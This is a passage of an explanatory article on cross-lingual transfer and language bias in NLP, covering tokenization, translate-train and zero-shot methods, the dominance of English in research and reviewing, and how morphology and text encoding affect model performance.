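# Applying English-built language technology to other languages: cross-lingual transfer and language bias

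## What are cross-lingual transfer and language bias?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer programs to work with human language, such as translation services, search engines, spam filters and chatbots. People speak around 7,000 languages, but researchers have designed, trained and tested most NLP methods mainly on English. These methods are English-centric, even when their makers present them as general.

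Cross-lingual transfer means using data, methods or abilities gained in one language to perform a task in another. The first is called the source language, and is very often English; the second is called the target language. Language bias is a systematic difference in how well, how cheaply or how faithfully a technology serves different languages. The two are related because transfer, a common remedy for languages that lack data, can also carry English assumptions into them.

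One example is sentiment classification, which means deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Suppose a good classifier exists for English tweets, and somebody in Tanzania wants one for Swahili.

### From collected text to a test score

*Is Machine Learning Speaking my Language?* (Wali, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual NLP pipeline. Developers gather text, clean it, train a model on it and use the model to make predictions. For most tasks, people also have to label examples with the right answers.

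Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2023) did all of this in *AfriSenti* for tweets in 14 African languages, including Swahili. Amharic was the only African language that Twitter's language filter supported, so the team searched by country and by word lists, then removed tweets in the wrong language. They also removed links and user names from the text. Three native speakers labelled each Swahili tweet, and the team used the majority label, discarding any tweet on which all three disagreed. One tweet labelled "positive" opens "Asante sana watu wa Sirari" (thank you very much, people of Sirari) and goes on to describe the townspeople's love for their member of parliament.

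The team then split the Swahili tweets into three sets. A model learns from the training set of 1,811 tweets by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Developers use a smaller set of 454 tweets to tune settings. The remaining 749 tweets form the test set, which the model has not seen, and researchers report the model's score on them.

The English counterpart is the sentiment task in *TweetEval* (2020), which has the same three labels. Its training set has 45,615 tweets (*NTULM*, 2022), about 25 times as many as the Swahili one.

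A low-resource language has little digital text, labelled data or tooling, however many people speak it; a high-resource language has plenty of all three. *Artificially Fluent* (Jaffer and Sayer, 2025) cites figures showing that English makes up about half of the web and is spoken by 19% of the world's people, while Swahili makes up under 0.1% of the web and is spoken by about 1.2%. Swahili is nonetheless one of the three most spoken languages in Africa. Joshi and colleagues rank languages on a six-class scale by how much labelled and unlabelled data they have.

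Some low-resource languages are better placed than others. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) treats Luxembourgish as close to a best case, since its speakers live in a multilingual setting and its structure resembles that of neighbouring high-resource languages. Linguistic typology is the study of such structural similarities and differences, and of how far languages can vary.

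### Pretraining, fine-tuning and tokens

A set of 1,811 tweets is too small to teach a model Swahili, so modern systems learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict missing or next words in a large amount of raw text without human labels. In fine-tuning, developers train the same model further on a smaller dataset, such as the labelled tweets, for a particular purpose.

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the standard example of a pretrained model. It learned by filling in hidden words, and the English version was trained on about 3.3 billion words from Wikipedia and books. According to Wali and colleagues, pretraining on that scale takes days on a dozen processors, while fine-tuning takes hours on one. Most teams therefore download a pretrained model and only fine-tune it, which works if one exists for their language.

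A multilingual model is a single model trained on text in many languages. Multilingual BERT, an early one, was trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. *A Survey on Multilingual Large Language Models* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that low-resource languages will benefit from what they share with high-resource ones.

Nearly all of today's large language models are multilingual to some degree, though few were built with that aim. *Left Behind* (2026) sorts eight of them by training data. It classes Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro as "English-first", with other languages a secondary outcome, unlike Aya Expanse, whose developers aimed for broad language coverage from the start. Users often give large language models an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples, instead of fine-tuning them, and that can be enough. For sentiment analysis in Setswana, a language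 of southern Africa, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found that GPT-5 with a few examples beat every smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on Setswana data.

Before any of these models processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. In *SwahBERT*, Martin, Mswahili and colleagues (2022) ran the four-word sentence "Wananchi wanatarajia fursa kedekede" (roughly, citizens expect more opportunity) through multilingual BERT's tokenizer, which split it into twelve tokens. "Wananchi" alone became "wa", "nan" and "chi". One of the tokenizers the team built from Swahili text kept all four words whole. Swahili has less than 1% of the roughly 120,000 entries in multilingual BERT's vocabulary, so most Swahili words have no entry of their own and the tokenizer has to build them from fragments.

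### A method, labelled data or a trained model

For the person in Tanzania, three different things could carry over from English, and people call all of them "transfer."

One thing that can be transferred from English is the method. Martin and colleagues kept BERT's design and training exercises but trained it on 16 million words of Swahili from news sites, Wikipedia and a Tanzanian discussion forum. That is about one two-hundredth of the text used for English BERT. They then fine-tuned the model on labeled Swahili data for sentiment analysis and other tasks. With this approach, both the raw text and the labels have to come from the target language, and any assumptions about language in the method carry over.

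The developer can also translate the labelled English tweets into Swahili, keep each label, and train a Swahili classifier on the result, an approach called translate-train. García Ferrero (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing*, points out that for classification the labels can stay as they are, since a positive tweet should still be positive in translation. Labels attached to particular words are harder to transfer. If "France" is labelled "location" in "Obama visited France", a program has to find "Francia" in the Spanish sentence and move the label there.

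The developer can instead translate each incoming Swahili tweet into English and classify it with the unchanged English classifier, an approach called translate-test.

Both routes depend on a decent translation system, and most translation systems learn from parallel text, which is the same content in two or more languages, matched sentence by sentence. For example, *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) pairs "Pesa kwa matibabu hunifanya niwe na wasiwasi" with "Money for treatment makes me anxious". Translated text also has unnatural features, called translationese, that set it apart from text first written in the language. The Swahili in real tweets may therefore be rather different from the Swahili in the translated tweets used to train a classifier.

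Alternatively, the developer can fine-tune a multilingual model on the English tweets only, then apply it to Swahili ones. This is called zero-shot transfer because the model has seen zero labelled examples in the target language. It relies on the model having learned enough Swahili in pretraining, and representing the two languages similarly enough that what it learned from the English tweets also applies to Swahili. *NaijaSenti* (2022) tested this method from English tweets to Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Nigerian Pidgin. Languages other than English can also be the source. Muhammad and colleagues had no training tweets in Oromo, an Ethiopian language, and got their best Oromo results from a model fine-tuned on Hausa.

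A project can borrow both its method and its data. Martin and colleagues built a Swahili model with a borrowed method, then trained it on a Swahili dataset they had made for recognising emotions. More than a quarter of that dataset came from English datasets, translated with Google's translator and corrected by a native speaker.

Large language models blur the categories further, since one model can translate, classify and answer. *Left Behind* includes a condition in which the model translates a Kazakh or Mongolian question into English, answers it in English, and translates the answer back. This is translate-test within a single conversation, and also an example of an English pivot, which is a passage through English between an input and an output in other languages. A pivot can be written out in steps, as it is here, or happen unseen inside the model.

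Cross-lingual transfer is usually measured by the cross-lingual gap, the difference between a model's scores in the source language and a target language on the same task. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) compared twenty models released since 2024. Scores in the target languages were often slightly lower than in the source language, and transfer had clearly improved over time. They argue that the gap alone is a poor measure of transfer, since it can widen simply because a model gets better at the task in English.

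### The forms of language bias

Lower accuracy is the form of language bias that people notice first. Muhammad and colleagues report that many researchers consider basic sentiment classification solved, with accuracy of up to 97.5% on some high-resource data. The best model in their own paper scored about 63 on Swahili tweets. Tweets are messier than the film reviews behind such claims, so language explains only part of the gap.

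Companies commonly charge for language models by the token, and a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. A tokenizer that turns four Swahili words into twelve tokens therefore makes Swahili more expensive to process and reduces how much Swahili text the model can take in. The token premium is the number of tokens a text needs in a given language divided by the number its English version needs.

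English assumptions about structure are harder to see, because no line of code mentions English. English mostly puts separate words in a fairly fixed order. Swahili builds much more into the word itself. For example, "alimpikia" means roughly "she cooked for him", with separate parts for the subject, the past tense, the object, "cook" and "for". A language's morphology is the way it builds words from smaller meaningful parts. According to *Why You Should Do NLP Beyond English* (Ruder, 2020), older models that predicted each word from the few words before it depended on the English pattern and did significantly worse on languages with rich morphology and free word order. Bella and colleagues call bias that comes from the design of a technology "language modelling bias".

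A model's output in another language can also follow English phrasing or include content from English-speaking countries. Xu and colleagues cite research in which models writing in Arabic usually favored content suited to a Western setting over content relevant to Arabic speakers.

Tests have the same problem. Many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for other languages are translations of English ones and keep the same situations. Ruder mentions COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, which includes situations that many people in the world have never experienced. A low score on a translated version may reflect the question as much as the model's grasp of the language.

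Finally, researchers neglect languages other than English. In March 2020 Google released 24 small versions of BERT, intended for teams without much computing power. Wali and colleagues note that all 24 were for English only. Such models would clearly have been useful to teams working on low-resource languages, who have little data and often little money.

### Language bias and social bias

In wider discussions of AI, "bias" usually means prejudice for or against groups of people, such as women or Muslims. Xu and colleagues call this demographic bias and distinguish it from language bias, as does *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism* (2024). In one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations, a receptionist calls a doctor, and the model fills in "him" for the doctor and never "her". Demographic bias can occur in a model that handles only English, whereas language bias needs at least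 two languages because it is a difference in how the technology treats them.

Language bias and demographic bias sometimes overlap. Xu and colleagues classify the preference for Western content in Arabic as demographic bias, treating it as a bias between cultures. It fits language bias just as well, since it fails people who write in Arabic.

The amount of social bias can also depend on the language. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested eleven models on the same scenarios in English and Mandarin. Gender bias was about half as large in English as in Mandarin, while for race the pattern was reversed. An audit in only one language would have understated one of the two biases.

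A model can appear fair because it handles a language poorly. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) measured how far models favour stereotypes and found scores near zero on test items generated directly in Swahili and Yorùbá. According to the paper, this is probably because the models had a limited command of the two languages. A model that can barely process a sentence is unlikely to favour the stereotype in it.

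## Why is so much of the field built and tested on English?

English became the default partly because researchers moved from hand-written rules to machine learning. Experts had mostly written the rules for early NLP systems with a particular language in mind, but machine learning needed labelled text. For many years, a standard source was the Penn Treebank, a collection of English Wall Street Journal articles with the grammar marked up. People tested new methods on it because earlier researchers had done so. Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022) argue in *Square One Bias in NLP* that the field still has a prototype experiment of this kind, in which researchers train a standard model on labelled English data and try to raise its accuracy.

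### How much of the research is on English

*Linguistically Naïve != Language Independent* (Bender, 2009) surveyed the 119 long papers from the 2008 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), one of the field's main meetings. Of the 128 studies of a single language in those papers, 81 (63%) were on English. Other studies covered pairs of languages, as in translation, and every pair included English.

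Sabrina Mielke found that 87% of papers at the same conference covered English, a figure that Bender quotes in a 2019 essay for the online magazine The Gradient. The two figures are compatible because Mielke counted papers and Bender counted studies. Mielke would count a paper that tests a method on English and nine other languages as one English paper, while Bender would count it as ten studies, one of them on English.

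Ruder and colleagues found that 69.4% of the 461 papers presented as talks at ACL 2021 tested only on English. That included all the papers on sentiment analysis but none of the 58 papers in the area for translation and multilingual work. Without that area, the English-only share is about 79%.

The most recent count is in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026). Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues used a language model to sort 7,906 papers from 2023 to 2025 by the languages they study, and it classed 6,152 (78%) as English. If an abstract named no language but mentioned a well-known English benchmark, the model classed the paper as English.

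| Papers | What the researchers counted | English |
|---|---|---|
| ACL 2004 | Papers that study English (Mielke) | 87% |
| ACL 2008 | Papers that study English (Mielke) | 87% |
| ACL 2008 | Single-language studies (Bender) | 63% |
| ACL 2016 | Papers that study English (Mielke) | 90% |
| ACL 2021 | Talks that test only on English (Ruder and colleagues) | 69% |
| Six sets of conference papers, 2023–2025 | Papers that a model classed as English (Barkhordar and colleagues) | 78% |

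Even careful readers disagree about which languages a paper studies. Gagnier and Kirubakaran (2026), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation of Automated Language of Study Extraction*, each labelled the same 431 papers and gave identical answers for only 73%. The rise from 69% to 78% may therefore not be a real change, but these counts show no clear sign of a fall. Søgaard (2022), in *Should We Ban English NLP for a Year?*, reached the same conclusion about the decade before 2022. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, found that the gap between English and other languages was growing in safety research.

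### Speakers, money and state support

In 2020, Joshi and colleagues sorted roughly 2,500 languages into six classes by how much labelled data and raw text each had. About 88% fell into class 0, the "left-behinds", which have virtually none of either. Class 1 languages have some raw text, and class 2 languages also have a few labelled datasets. Class 3 languages have a strong presence on the web but too little labelled data. Class 4 languages have about as much raw text as those in class 5 but less labelled data. Class 5, the "winners", had seven members: English, Spanish, German, Japanese, French, Arabic and Mandarin. Researchers still use the scheme. For example, *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) uses it in an audit of 51 benchmarks.

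The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's class. Blasi and colleagues (2022) compared the number of speakers with the speakers' economic power and, Søgaard reports, concluded that economic power drives the development of language technology.

Both studies predate the boom in large language models. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent data on 6,003 languages. It uses archived copies of Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models and datasets, from each December between 2020 and 2025, and ranks the languages for each year by the number of models available.

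The number of models per language roughly follows a power law, in which the language at rank k has C/k^α models, where C is a constant. For about the first 116 ranks, α is 0.89, so doubling the rank leaves a little over half as many models. Beyond that, α is 1.69, and doubling the rank leaves less than a third as many. The change comes at Maithili, a language of India and Nepal. Almost all the languages ranked above it are official languages of states or international bodies.

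English has about ten times as many models as even this steep curve predicts. It gained up to 50,000 models in a single year, while languages near the bottom, such as Kuanyama in Namibia and Angola, gained about four a year on average. Absolute gains would diverge like this even if every language grew at the same percentage rate, so English's distance from the curve is better evidence of its dominance.

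Occhini and colleagues found that the concentration increased when they counted only models and datasets that each cover a single language. This count leaves out multilingual models, which could distort the picture because a developer can list a hundred languages for one model. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all languages have equal shares and approaches 1 when one language has everything, rose from 0.910 to 0.966. The study measures effort rather than quality, since a model on Hugging Face shows that somebody worked on a language but not that the model is useful.

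The study also found that, among languages with at least one model, speaker numbers account for only about 30% of the variation in the number of models. A language with ten times as many speakers has only about twice as many models. Nigerian Pidgin, with about 85 million speakers, has ten models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Latin and Old English also have relatively many models for languages without native speakers.

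Wealth alone does not explain the pattern either. In Nigeria, 14.7% of languages have at least one model, compared with 14% in the United States and 6.8% in Australia. Finland's small Saami languages, by contrast, have many models for their size. Occhini and colleagues attribute this to the European Union's support for minority languages. Wealth seems to help a language mainly when a state or institution spends some of it on that language.

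Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, trace these differences to colonial rule. They compare Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers and very little presence on the websites that supply training text, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a large presence for its size. In their view, the term "low-resource" makes the result of political decisions sound like a defect of the language. The geographic pattern fits their account but does not separate the effects of colonial history from those of present-day poverty or weak state support.

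### From data to careers and back

Once a language is ahead, the ordinary incentives of research tend to keep it there, starting with the data available. In August 2019, a public catalogue of language resources listed 961 for English and another 121 for American English, compared with 216 for German and 103 for Mandarin, which has more than twice as many native speakers as English.

Datasets become benchmarks, which researchers use to judge what counts as progress. Søgaard gives the example of the ACL's online ranking of the best part-of-speech taggers, programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. The ranking used the English Penn Treebank, so only a tagger for English could reach the top. Many other languages have no benchmark. In Occhini and colleagues' data, the chance that a language has at least one falls below 50% at about rank 196.

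Researchers tend to work on languages that already have benchmarks. In her 2019 essay, Bender wrote that reviewers often mistake the best result on English for the best result on the task, and then cannot judge a paper that has no English score for comparison. Søgaard cites a finding by Blasi and colleagues that papers on other languages also attract fewer citations. Researchers need publications and citations to get jobs, so they have a personal reason to choose English. Many then produce more English data. At ACL 2021, 77% of the papers in the area for new resources and evaluation tested only on English.

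Students learn early to work with English data. Ruder and colleagues asked teachers of introductory NLP courses about the first experiment they present, and 71 replied. More than three quarters used English data, although in about two thirds of the classes most students shared a native language other than English. Fewer than a quarter of the teachers were native English speakers. The first experiment in each of five well-known textbooks, published between 1999 and 2019, also used English, in one case paired with French.

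Researchers who work on a language other than English have extra work to do. They may have to build the dataset, run older systems on it for comparison, and persuade reviewers that the language matters.

### How reviewers treat papers on other languages

Bender also claimed that reviewers see work on other languages as "language specific", and so less important than the same work on English. Barkhordar and colleagues tested this on 15,645 reviews of the 7,906 papers they had sorted.

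Language-of-study bias is a systematic difference in how reviewers treat a paper because of the language it studies rather than its scientific merit. Negative bias means dismissing the work over its language, or treating another language, often English, as the required standard. Positive bias means praising the choice of language without engaging with the method. Whether a request for results in another language is biased depends on the paper's aims. A reviewer who requires Japanese results from a paper that covers only Korean is biased, but the same request is fair if the authors claim that their method works across languages.

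The team had NLP experts label 529 passages from reviews. At least three people judged each passage, with access to the full paper. They found negative bias in 73 passages, positive bias in 17 and neither in 439. The team then gave the same passages to six language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human labels, scoring 87 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, so the team ran it on the whole collection.

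| Language of the paper | Reviews | Reviews with bias |
|---|---|---|
| English | 12,125 | 0.4% |
| One language other than English | 676 | 14.8% |
| Chinese only (part of the row above) | 352 | 10.5% |
| Several languages, named | 1,913 | 4.2% |
| Several languages, not named | 595 | 0.3% |

The rate for papers on a single other language was about 40 times the rate for English. Among reviews of those papers, 71 contained negative bias and 31 contained positive bias.

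Reviewers most often complained that a method did not cover enough languages, though the authors had never claimed that it would. This complaint made up 62% of the negative passages that the experts labelled. One reviewer objected that a method was "only tested in Chinese". In another 16%, the reviewer played down the paper's impact, for example because few people would benefit. In 12%, the reviewer asked the authors to justify their choice of language ("Why restricting it to Sanskrit?"), and in 9%, the reviewer wanted English results as proof. Reviewers of papers on English also asked for more languages, but made almost none of the other complaints.

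The fortyfold difference is a rough estimate, because the model flagged only 45 reviews of English papers and small changes in its judgement would change the ratio a lot. The model also had only the title, abstract and review to work from, not the full paper. Reviewers showed more bias against papers that present datasets than against papers that present models, so if work on other languages more often takes the form of a dataset, that explains part of the difference. But most public reviews are of accepted papers, so the data probably leave out biased reviews that led to rejection. The study counted remarks and did not measure how often they changed a decision, though I would be surprised if none did.

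### The Bender rule

The Bender rule is "Always name the language(s) you're working on." Bender gave this advice in 2011, and several researchers independently named it after her in 2019. She reasoned that when authors don't name English, their methods look independent of language, although a method can depend on English without containing any rules of English grammar. By contrast, a paper with "Korean" in its title looks narrow. The same mistake appears in the Port-Royal grammar of 1660, which treated French word order as natural and explained German as a departure from it.

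Papers that work on English without naming it also distort the counts. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019) found that English was only the second most common language in paper titles, even though far more work deals with English than any other language. *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (2023) searched papers for language names, so it probably undercounts English for the same reason.

In *Do we Name the Languages we Study?* (2022), Ducel, Fort and colleagues checked how many authors follow the rule. They labelled 970 papers by hand and used them to train a program that classified nearly 14,000. In 32% of the hand-labelled ACL papers, the authors should have named the language they studied but did not. The figure was 8% at LREC, a conference devoted to language resources. The rates at both conferences had changed little over the decades, apart from an improvement at ACL in 2020 that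 may reflect Bender's essay.

Following the rule of naming the languages studied may expose a paper to more biased reviews. In Barkhordar and colleagues' data, 4.2% of reviews of multilingual papers that named their languages contained biased remarks, compared with 0.3% for multilingual papers that did not. Part of that difference may come from the detection method, since the model could not detect languages that authors named only in the body of a paper.

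### The case for working on English first

The best argument for a common default language is that it makes results comparable. To find out whether a new technique helps, a researcher should change that technique and keep everything else the same. If everyone uses the same English benchmark, others can check the result and compare it with earlier ones. English also has the most data and a large market that gives companies quick feedback. Other languages can benefit later from work done on English. The Swahili version of BERT, for example, uses a design that Google developed on English.

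Ruder and colleagues reply that a technique's effects may depend on the setting. They cite work on pruning, which shrinks a model by removing some of its connections. In translation for low-resource languages, pruning hurt performance on rare cases but made models more robust on unfamiliar kinds of text. This pattern did not appear where data was plentiful, so researchers who tested only on English would have missed it. Since nobody can test every setting, Ruder and colleagues recommend trying a technique in a random selection of relevant ones.

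Two papers would be harder to compare if their settings were chosen at random. That is one reason to use a shared benchmark, but the benchmark need not be in English. Universal Dependencies, a project that marks up grammar in many languages under common guidelines, allows comparison across languages, although its guidelines may suit unusual languages less well.

Søgaard challenges the argument from data. GPT-2, an early large language model, was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, and he estimates that at least the hundred largest languages have that much. This is a good reply for those languages but a weak one for the thousands of others, and newer models train on far more text.

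Søgaard also suggests that the ACL could reject all papers on English for a year, or set quotas for them that laboratories could trade like carbon permits. ACL 2022 accepted 702 papers, so even a one-year ban would produce a lot of work on other languages. He concedes that researchers could get around a ban by machine-translating their favourite English dataset, but he expects that many would invest in new data instead, because researchers know the faults of translated datasets.

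## How can a method with no rules of English in it still depend on English?

Researchers who test only on English often say that their method would work for any language because it learns from data and contains no rules of grammar. In Bender's survey of the 2008 ACL conference, 16 papers explicitly claimed that their methods applied to other languages, but only seven of them tested on more than one language. She argues that a method without grammar rules can still rely on facts about English, because its developers chose and adjusted it based on English results. She compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and then does badly on new ones.

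### Counting word sequences

Bender's first example is the n-gram model, the older type that predicts each word from the few words before it. It does so with counts from a training text. For sequences of three words, the calculation is:

P("house" after "in my") = count of "in my house" ÷ count of "in my"

If the text contains "in my" 200 times and "in my house" 10 times, the estimated probability that "house" follows "in my" is 5%. This formula can be applied to any language, but its success depends partly on English having few word endings and a fairly fixed word order.

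Word endings matter because the model treats every distinct word as a separate item. The English phrase "in my houses" consists of three common words, so if the whole phrase is missing from the training text, the model can fall back on its counts for "in my" and "my houses". Turkish speakers say it in one word, "evlerimde", which combines "ev" (house), "ler" (plural), "im" (my) and "de" (in). If that word is missing, the model has no counts for it and no way to connect it with "evde" (in the house) or "evlerim" (my houses). Turkish has many such words. In text with matching content, *Anything Goes?* (2025) counted about 467,000 different words in Turkish and 140,000 in English.

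*Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models* (Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) illustrates flexible word order with the Czech sentence "Robot maluje kočku" (the robot paints the cat). The ending of "kočku" shows that the cat is being painted, so all six orders of the three words are grammatical and mean much the same. Suppose this statement appears 60 times in a Czech text, spread evenly over the six orders. The sequence "maluje kočku" then occurs only 20 times, compared with 60 if the original order were fixed. In longer sentences, related words can also be too far apart for the model to count them together.

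Current language models use a neural network called the transformer, which takes in far more text at once than earlier models, and their tokenizers split rare words into reusable pieces. Word order still affects them. Mayer Martins and colleagues trained small transformers on 650,000 sentences of European Parliament speeches in each of ten languages, then trained others on the same sentences with the words rearranged. They drew one reordering for each sentence length and applied it to every sentence of that length, so the new order was odd but consistent.

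The team measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that came next. Surprisal rose in every language as the order became more irregular. Reversing whole sentences made little difference, so the models seem to depend on regular order rather than any particular order. Czech, Finnish and other free-order languages were no more robust to scrambling, as a group, than fixed-order languages such as English and French. Features of a language's vocabulary, including how often its words recur and how many tokens they take, predicted its robustness much better.

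### Splitting words into roots and endings

Bender's second example is a program that Dasgupta and Ng published in 2007. It learns to split words into roots and endings from unlabelled text. Its F-score, which penalises both missed and false splits, was 79.4 in English, 66.2 in Turkish and 66.5 in Finnish. It still beat the best systems from a 2006 competition on Turkish and Finnish.

The program looks for a word that also appears inside a longer word. If a text contains both "walk" and "walking", it proposes "ing" as an ending. This works well in English, where the bare root of a verb is an ordinary word. In Turkish, the bare root "yürü" (walk) appears only as a familiar command, while other uses have endings, as in "yürüdü" (walked). Finnish verbs also appear as bare roots in only a few contexts, and some never do. The program is therefore less likely to find the root as a separate word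 in these languages.

Turkish and Finnish also have vowel harmony, in which the vowels of an ending change to suit those of the root. The Turkish plural is "ler" in "evler" (houses) but "lar" in "arabalar" (cars). Dasgupta and Ng's program allowed for changes in the spelling of roots, as in "happy" and "happiness", but not in the spelling of endings, so it would tend to treat "ler" and "lar" as two unrelated endings.

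Bender offers this explanation as speculation and did not test it by changing the program. She also grants that a task can be harder in one language than in another. For example, programs that convert letters to sounds do worse on English than on German, Dutch or French, because English spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation. A low score in Turkish could therefore come from a hidden assumption or from Turkish itself. She advises looking for a hidden assumption before attributing the score to the language.

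Developers can use linguistic typology to find such assumptions. For example, an atlas that Bender recommends lists 382 of 894 languages as using mainly suffixes to inflect words. A program that looks only for suffixes would suit those languages and do badly on many others. Bender suggests a system could first identify the type of language and then choose settings to match, which would take far less work than writing rules for each language.

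Developers also need to test on languages that really differ. Bender (2011), in *On Achieving and Evaluating Language-Independence in NLP*, complained that the field did not do this systematically. Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024), in *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, found 110 papers that claimed to cover a typologically diverse set of languages. The papers shared no definition of diversity, and one used only English, French and Spanish. They also showed that a skewed choice of test languages can make a multilingual method look better than it is.

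### Spaces, spelling and correct answers

A common first step in NLP is to split text at spaces and punctuation, but written Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words. In *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) compared words across languages and had to run a separate program to find the words in Japanese and Thai. Any mistakes by that program carry over into later steps, a source of error that English mostly avoids.

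Many methods also assume that a word has one standard spelling. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) lists several exceptions. Writers of Arabic and Hebrew can include or omit the marks for vowels, and people commonly write South Asian languages in both a native script and the Latin alphabet. A model may then have to learn each spelling of a word separately, with fewer examples of each.

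Scoring can depend on English too. Exact-match scoring counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer. Scoring programs for English often delete "a", "an" and "the" first, so that "the Nile" matches "Nile". Finnish has no articles, but its nouns take case endings, which these programs don't remove. If the reference answer is "Helsinki" and a model outputs "Helsingissä" (in Helsinki), the answer gets no credit.

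### English concepts in other languages' dictionaries

Princeton WordNet is a database that groups English words by meaning and records how the groups are related, such as that a dog is an animal. Builders of similar databases for other languages have often started by translating WordNet's groups. The new database then includes the English concepts but may leave out those that English has no word for. Japanese speakers, for example, normally call an older brother "ani" and a younger one "otōto", and a database with a single entry for "brother" loses the distinction.

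Verbs can be harder to match. Ponti, O'Horan and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Language Variation and Universals*, point out that Korean has no precise equivalent of "open". Two Korean verbs partly overlap with it. "Ppaeda" means to remove something from a tight fit and can describe opening a drawer, while "pyeolchida" means to spread out something flat, such as a hand.

Bella, Giunchiglia and colleagues call mismatches like these language modelling bias. "Modelling" here means representing a language in a system, whether or not the system predicts text. More data would not remove the bias, because a database with thousands more Korean verbs would still distort them if each had to match an English concept. Helm, Bella and colleagues argued in 2024 that the bias causes epistemic injustice, which in philosophy means wronging people in their capacity as knowers.

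The group's alternative is the Universal Knowledge Core, a lexicon organised around concepts instead of the words of one language. It can record lexical gaps, where a language has no word for a concept. *Layers of technology in pluriversal design* (2024) acknowledges that the wider project also began with the "Anglo-centric" WordNet format and has had to rework it.

Large language models contain no such database, but they may cause a similar problem. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) warns that they may invent technical terms by translating literally from English, even where specialists already have an established term. The worry is reasonable because so much of their training text is English, but the paper presents it as a risk, not a measured effect.

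### Are some languages harder to model?

To test whether some languages are inherently harder to model, researchers have trained language models on several languages under similar conditions. In *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018) used translations of the same sentences so that no language had an easier subject. Their models did worse on languages with many word endings, and the difference almost vanished when the team removed the endings. They noted that the models may have handled endings badly, or the endings may have carried extra information that is hard for any model to predict.

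Much of the same team tried again in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019), using translations of the Bible in 69 languages, but failed to reproduce the result. Simpler statistics, such as the number of different words in a text, predicted difficulty better than their measure of morphology. A language with many endings usually has many different words, so the two findings are partly compatible.

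Park and colleagues (2021) suggested that tokenizers partly caused the disadvantage of languages with rich morphology. According to Shani and colleagues, Park's team found that these languages lost much of their disadvantage when the tokenizer split words at meaningful boundaries. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that Wan (2022) went further and denied that morphology was a cause at all.

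### Bytes and the size of a training set

Another possibility is that the training sets were not really equal. Researchers often measure text in bytes, the units computers use to store it. UTF-8, by far the most common way to store text, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Russian or Arabic letter and three for a Georgian letter or a Chinese character.

The byte premium is the number of bytes a text needs in one language divided by the number the same content needs in English. It depends on both the number of characters and the number of bytes per character. "Thank you" takes 9 bytes, including the space. The Georgian "მადლობა" has seven letters of three bytes each, or 21 bytes, so its byte premium is 21 ÷ 9, or about 2.3. The Mandarin "谢谢" also uses three bytes per character but has only two characters, so it takes 6 bytes and its premium is about 0.7.

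One phrase is too little text for a reliable figure. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, used up to 100,000 matched passages for each pair of languages. The last column of this table uses some of their premiums to show how much English text is equivalent to one gigabyte (1,000 megabytes) of text in each language.

| Language | Byte premium | Content of 1 GB, as English text |
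|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.10 | 196 MB |
| Georgian | 4.34 | 230 MB |
| Tamil | 2.73 | 366 MB |
| Hindi | 2.37 | 422 MB |
| Russian | 1.82 | 549 MB |
| Swahili | 1.07 | 935 MB |
| Finnish | 1.06 | 944 MB |
| Turkish | 1.04 | 957 MB |

A developer who gives every language one gigabyte therefore gives Georgian less than a quarter as much content as English. Arnett and colleagues also found that corrected figures predicted benchmark scores better than the reported ones, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

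### Three explanations for the gap

*Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) compares agglutinative and fusional languages. An agglutinative language such as Turkish tends to string together parts that each have one meaning, as in "ev-ler-im-de" (house-plural-my-in, "in my houses"). A fusional language tends to pack several meanings into one part, as in Spanish "hablo" (I speak), where the "o" marks person, number and tense. Arnett and Bergen count English as fusional.

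They first confirmed that a gap existed. They reanalysed an earlier study of 50 languages, allowing for how much training text each language had, and examined the benchmark scores of several multilingual models. They also compared 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages with matched numbers of tokens. In all three analyses, models performed better on fusional languages.

For the small models, the measure was perplexity, which is based on the average surprisal per token. For a text of n tokens:

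perplexity = exp(total surprisal ÷ n)

A perplexity of 100 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

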